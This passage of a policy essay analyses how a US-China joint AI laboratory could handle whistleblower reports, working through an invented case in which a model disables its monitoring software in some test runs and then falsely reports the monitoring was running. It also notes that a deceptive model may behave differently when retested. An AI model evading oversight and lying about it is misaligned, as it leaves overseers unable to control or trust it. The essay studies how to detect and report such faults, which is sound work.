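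Some American officials worry about where such talks could lead. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But a line that only carries messages imposes no rules on either country's companies, which may be why an administration hostile to international regulation accepted it.

False alarms are likely, since researchers often disagree about whether a strange result means anything. A mistaken warning might lead the other country to shut down a useful system, and after several mistaken warnings its officials might stop paying attention. Technical staff in both countries could reduce these risks by stating how confident they are and correcting the message later. Officials would also need to accept that some warnings will be wrong. If they punish people for mistaken warnings, the next person with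 an uncertain but correct finding will wait for proof.

The channel could also help spies. A government could learn from the other side's genuine warnings, or send a false one to see how the other side reacts or to make it take a system offline. Restricting messages to technical facts does not solve this, because those facts are often the most valuable part. A limited report would reveal less but be harder to check. Reporting is probably worth the risk in an emergency that is already hurting people in both countries, but many officials would decide against it for an unexplained fault in an unreleased model.

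Companies and researchers might also tell their own government less if they know it could share their reports with the other. An engineer willing to tell CAISI about a fault might hesitate if Beijing could receive the report a day later. The governments could promise to remove names and methods, and to consult the company before sending anything that was not urgent. Without a promise like this, the channel could reduce the honest domestic reporting it depends on.

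## A worked example: reporting a deceptive model in a joint laboratory

In a joint laboratory, a warning could reach both governments without passing through a diplomatic channel, but whoever found the fault would still have to decide whom to tell. The case below and its numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-offs.

Suppose the United States and China run a laboratory in a third country. It trains one base model, and each government adapts its own version. Lin, a Chinese engineer, is seconded from a state institute in Beijing, which pays her salary and will decide her next post. While testing the base model, she finds that in 4 runs out of 50 it switched off the software monitoring it, then reported to the testers that the software had been running throughout. Both national versions probably have the same fault.

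Lin has three choices. She could send the two countries' joint safety board a full report with everything needed to reproduce the fault. She could send the board a limited report. Or she could tell only her own government.

### The value of each choice

Let H be the harm at stake, set at 100, and let p be how much a report raises the chance of a fix compared with silence. R is what the rival, which for Lin's side is the United States, gains from the report, and it counts as a loss. C is what Lin loses by reporting, such as goodwill or a promotion. The net value of a report is pH − R − C.

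| Choice | p | R | C | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report to the board | 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 60 − 30 − 15 = 15 |
| Limited report to the board | 0.45 | 5 | 5 | 45 − 5 − 5 = 35 |
| Report to the home government only | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 25 − 0 − 2 = 23 |

The full report gives the best chance of a fix, but it also gives American engineers a working method for evading the monitoring, and Beijing may blame Lin for that. Telling only Beijing carries little risk for her, but then the American half of the laboratory, which helped train the base model, never learns about the fault.

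The limited report is the best choice as long as engineers can still use it. When p falls to 0.33, the report's value drops to 23, the same as telling only Beijing, and below that it is no longer best. Whoever edits the report can therefore remove about a quarter of its usefulness, but not much more.

### What Lin would choose

Lin may care about the common good but care more about her own career. Suppose she gives the common good, pH − R, a weight of 0.1 but counts C in full. The full report is then worth 0.1 × 30 − 15 = −12 to her, the limited report 0.1 × 40 − 5 = −1, and telling only Beijing 0.1 × 25 − 2 = 0.5. Silence is worth 0, so she tells only Beijing.

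If the laboratory reduced the harm Lin would suffer for making the limited report from 5 to 1, the report's value to her would rise to 3 and she would choose it. She would choose it at any level of harm below 3.5, so protection worth a little over 1.5 to her would lead to a choice worth at least 12 more overall. The laboratory has to make the useful report nearly as safe for her as telling Beijing privately, but it doesn't have to remove all the harm.

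Which report the laboratory protects also matters. If it cut the cost of the full report to 1 and left the other costs unchanged, Lin would send the full report, with a net value of 29. With the same protection, a limited report would have a net value of 39.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of its real-world cases, and fear of retaliation had discouraged the whistleblower in more than 40 percent. The cases came from lists of well-known whistleblowers, so the rates for ordinary reports could be quite different. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive. Lin would send even the unprotected limited report if she gave the common good a weight above 0.2. But the sample leaves out people who noticed something wrong and kept quiet, and a laboratory needs to hear from them too.

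A reward of more than 1.5 for making the limited report could also change Lin's choice, just as the same amount of protection would. Beri and Baker favour rewards, citing American financial regulators that pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. But in a joint laboratory there may be no penalty to share, and Beijing might see American money paid to a Chinese engineer as a bribe, so protecting her job seems safer.

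### What the sum leaves out

Nobody knows R in advance. If an American reader could reconstruct the whole technique from the limited report, R would be 30 instead of 5. With the other numbers unchanged, the limited report is still the better choice unless the chance of full reconstruction is about 48 percent or more. This is fairly reassuring, but a skilled engineer may need only a small hint to reconstruct the technique.

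R also depends on which side calculates it. The table uses an R of 0 for the home-only report because the Americans learn nothing. But Beijing learns of a weakness in a model that Americans are using, which an American would count as a loss. If that loss were as large as the 30 for the full report, the home-only report would have a net value of −7.

The finding may be wrong. If only half of such findings were real, and R and C stayed the same, the limited report would be worth 12.5, the home-only report would be worth 10.5, and the full report would do more harm than good. Protection can also attract false reports. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment on corporate fraud in which protection increased reporting, but unfounded claims gave prosecutors less reason to investigate. An earlier version, *Whistle-Blower Protection*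 (2017), reports that stricter, "fact-based" protection reduced the problem.

Protecting only reports that prove true would work badly for alignment failures, because honest researchers often can't tell whether an odd result is real. A reasonable compromise would be to protect anyone who hands over the original logs and says how confident they are, even if the finding turns out to be wrong.

C covers only what happens to Lin. If she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that someone will punish her brother in China, and would count that as a loss of 100, her expected loss rises by 5. The protected limited report is then worth −2 to her, and she goes back to telling only Beijing. The European Union's whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), protects relatives only from retaliation in a work-related context. Even a broader law could do little for a man living in another country. Keeping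 Lin's name secret would probably help him more.

The sum also leaves out any penalty a government might impose for not being told. China's industry ministry reportedly punished Alibaba Cloud for being slow to tell it about the Log4j flaw. If Lin expected a penalty of more than 2.5 for leaving Beijing out, the protected limited report would again be worth less to Lin than the home-only report. The laboratory could reduce this danger by sending limited reports to both governments at the same time. Its founding agreement could say that this satisfies any duty its staff have to inform their governments. Lin might still secretly send Beijing the full details, and no procedure can reliably stop that.

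### From Lin to the safety board

Suppose the protection is good enough and Lin chooses the limited report. She gives it to a reporting officer from a neutral country, with the logs and the full details. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests sending reports to either a company's board or a designated government body, through a secure and possibly anonymous channel. In a joint laboratory, a government body would belong to one of the rivals, so the board is the better choice.

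The officer, who like an IAEA inspector takes no instructions from any government, passes the report to the board without Lin's name. SB 53, California's AI law, also has a rule worth copying, under which company directors accused of wrongdoing don't receive the regular briefing on the accusation. Under a similar rule, a board member who had overseen the faulty test would not see Lin's report until someone else had reviewed it.

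This step fails if the officer secretly answers to one government, perhaps hoping for a job there. The officer should therefore serve a long, non-renewable term.

Before the report leaves the office, the officer and Lin remove the prompts, the tools the model used, and the way it switched off the monitoring, because Bucknall and colleagues regard the techniques that bring out a model's full ability as particularly sensitive. The board still learns which version has the fault, that it appeared in 4 runs out of 50, that the model lied about it, and that both national versions are probably affected. The report also gives Lin's level of confidence and recommends keeping the model off outside networks for now.

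California again provides a precedent, because officials who pass on reports under SB 53 must consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The California Legislature also exempted the reports from the state's public records law. Editing could make the fault look milder than it is, as METR thought omissions had done for Anthropic's monitoring. To guard against this, the laboratory would keep the full version under joint seal, and Lin would have to approve the edited one. If she thought it misleading, she could attach a sentence saying so.

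### Checking the finding and halting the work

One American and one Chinese engineer open the sealed version together in a room without a network connection and rerun the test. The joint seal comes from work on plutonium detectors, where it protected spare copies of the machine. If the two engineers can't agree, an evaluator from a third country runs the test again. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private, which might let the evaluator use the prompts without being able to copy them. They also think rivals can evaluate monitoring systems together without the same risks as evaluating the models themselves, so the engineers could look for the weakness in the monitoring software before they argue about the model's motives.

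Even rivals within one country have found it hard to agree on this kind of checking. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

The engineers could also miss a real fault by running too few tests. If the model misbehaves in 8 percent of runs, independently each time, the chance that 20 runs show nothing is 0.92²⁰, or about 19 percent. With 50 runs it is under 2 percent. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way in the second test, which a deceptive model may not do. A clean result should therefore lead to further tests under different conditions before anyone closes the case.

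While the engineers work, someone has to be able to stop the model. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A board can't meet that quickly, so the engineer on duty, from either country, could cut the model's outside connections without asking anyone. Restarting the model would need the consent of the host country's regulator, much as ITER needed permission to begin assembly. The regulator has no power over copies already running in the United States and China, so each government would have to promise beforehand to take its own copies offline too.

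A halt may also expose the reporter. If the laboratory stops a model a day after Lin's test, her colleagues can guess who complained. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) uses a mathematical model in which a misbehaving agent threatens to punish anyone who reports them. It concludes that the recipient of reports must blur the link between a report and the response. The published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, explains that someone who responds too readily to reports ends up receiving none.

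The laboratory could use random inspections to make it harder for staff to infer when someone has filed a report. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a report in any month. If the laboratory halts the model only after reports, staff can infer from every halt that someone has complained. If it also halts the model in a random fifth of the other months, only about 21 percent of halts follow a report (0.05 ÷ 0.24). The extra halts take time, and managers in a hurry would be tempted to drop them. But the laboratory can't hide reports by ignoring some of them, as a fraud investigator might, because an ignored report could be the important one.

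### The answer and the appeal

The board has to answer Lin. The European Union requires organisations to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. California's deadline for reporting serious incidents to the state is 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. A joint laboratory could combine the two by requiring its board to acknowledge a report within a day and give a written decision within 15 days. If the board needs longer, it has to say why and set a new date.

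Delay pushes whistleblowers to report outside their organisation. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers made their first report to an outsider, but more than 80 percent made their last report to one. According to Transparency International's *UN agencies are failing whistleblowers*, the World Health Organization ignored Francesco Zambon's internal report for several months. He went public in December 2020 and resigned the following March.

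The board may reply by the deadline without addressing the concern, as Brendan Whelan found at the OPCW. Its decision should therefore include whether it accepts the finding, what it will do, and what evidence would change its mind. If the board doesn't send such a decision in time, the limited report would go automatically to the host country's regulator, so that Lin doesn't have to choose between waiting and breaking the rules.

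She may need two kinds of appeal. If she thinks the board is wrong about the model, she could ask a small panel of outside scientists to review the sealed evidence, as the space station's joint commission recommended for the leak. Both governments would have to accept the panel's members, so either could stall by rejecting every nominee.

If she thinks someone has punished her for reporting, she could go to the International Labour Organization's tribunal. José Bustani, the OPCW chief ousted under American pressure, filed his complaint there in July 2002, according to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, and won the next year. Whelan waited about five years from his censure to the ruling, by Al-Bab's dates.

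In February 2025 the tribunal hearing Zambon's appeal awarded him just 15,000 Swiss francs, because WHO should have distanced itself from a senior official's statements about him. The award was not for retaliation. The Whistleblowing International Network, which supported Zambon, says that the tribunal reviews its own judgments only on very narrow grounds and that only one of more than 160 applications for review has succeeded.

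A laboratory could improve Lin's chances by copying SB 53's rule on proof. Under that rule, once an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the rule would bind only the laboratory, so her institute in Beijing could still end the secondment.

The case of Vladimir Yakimetz shows how much a secondee's position can depend on the home government. Yakimetz joined the UN's Russian translation service in 1977. A United Nations summary says that his last contract, for 1983, described him as on secondment from the Soviet government. That February he applied for asylum in the United States. In December the UN wrote that he had no "expectancy of renewal without the involvement of all the parties originally concerned", who included the Soviet government (quoted in *Dissenting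 Opinion of Judge Schwebel*). Schwebel, a judge at the International Court of Justice, thought the UN had not really considered him for a permanent post, but most of the court let the decision stand in 1987.

The laboratory could avoid this by giving each secondee a direct contract that guarantees a post for several years if their home employer drops them after a report. Lin would also need the right to stay in the country. Beri and Baker suggest special American visas for foreign AI whistleblowers, but accepting one might make Lin look like a defector and put her brother in more danger. A residence permit from the neutral host country would attract less suspicion, especially if all staff received one on arrival.
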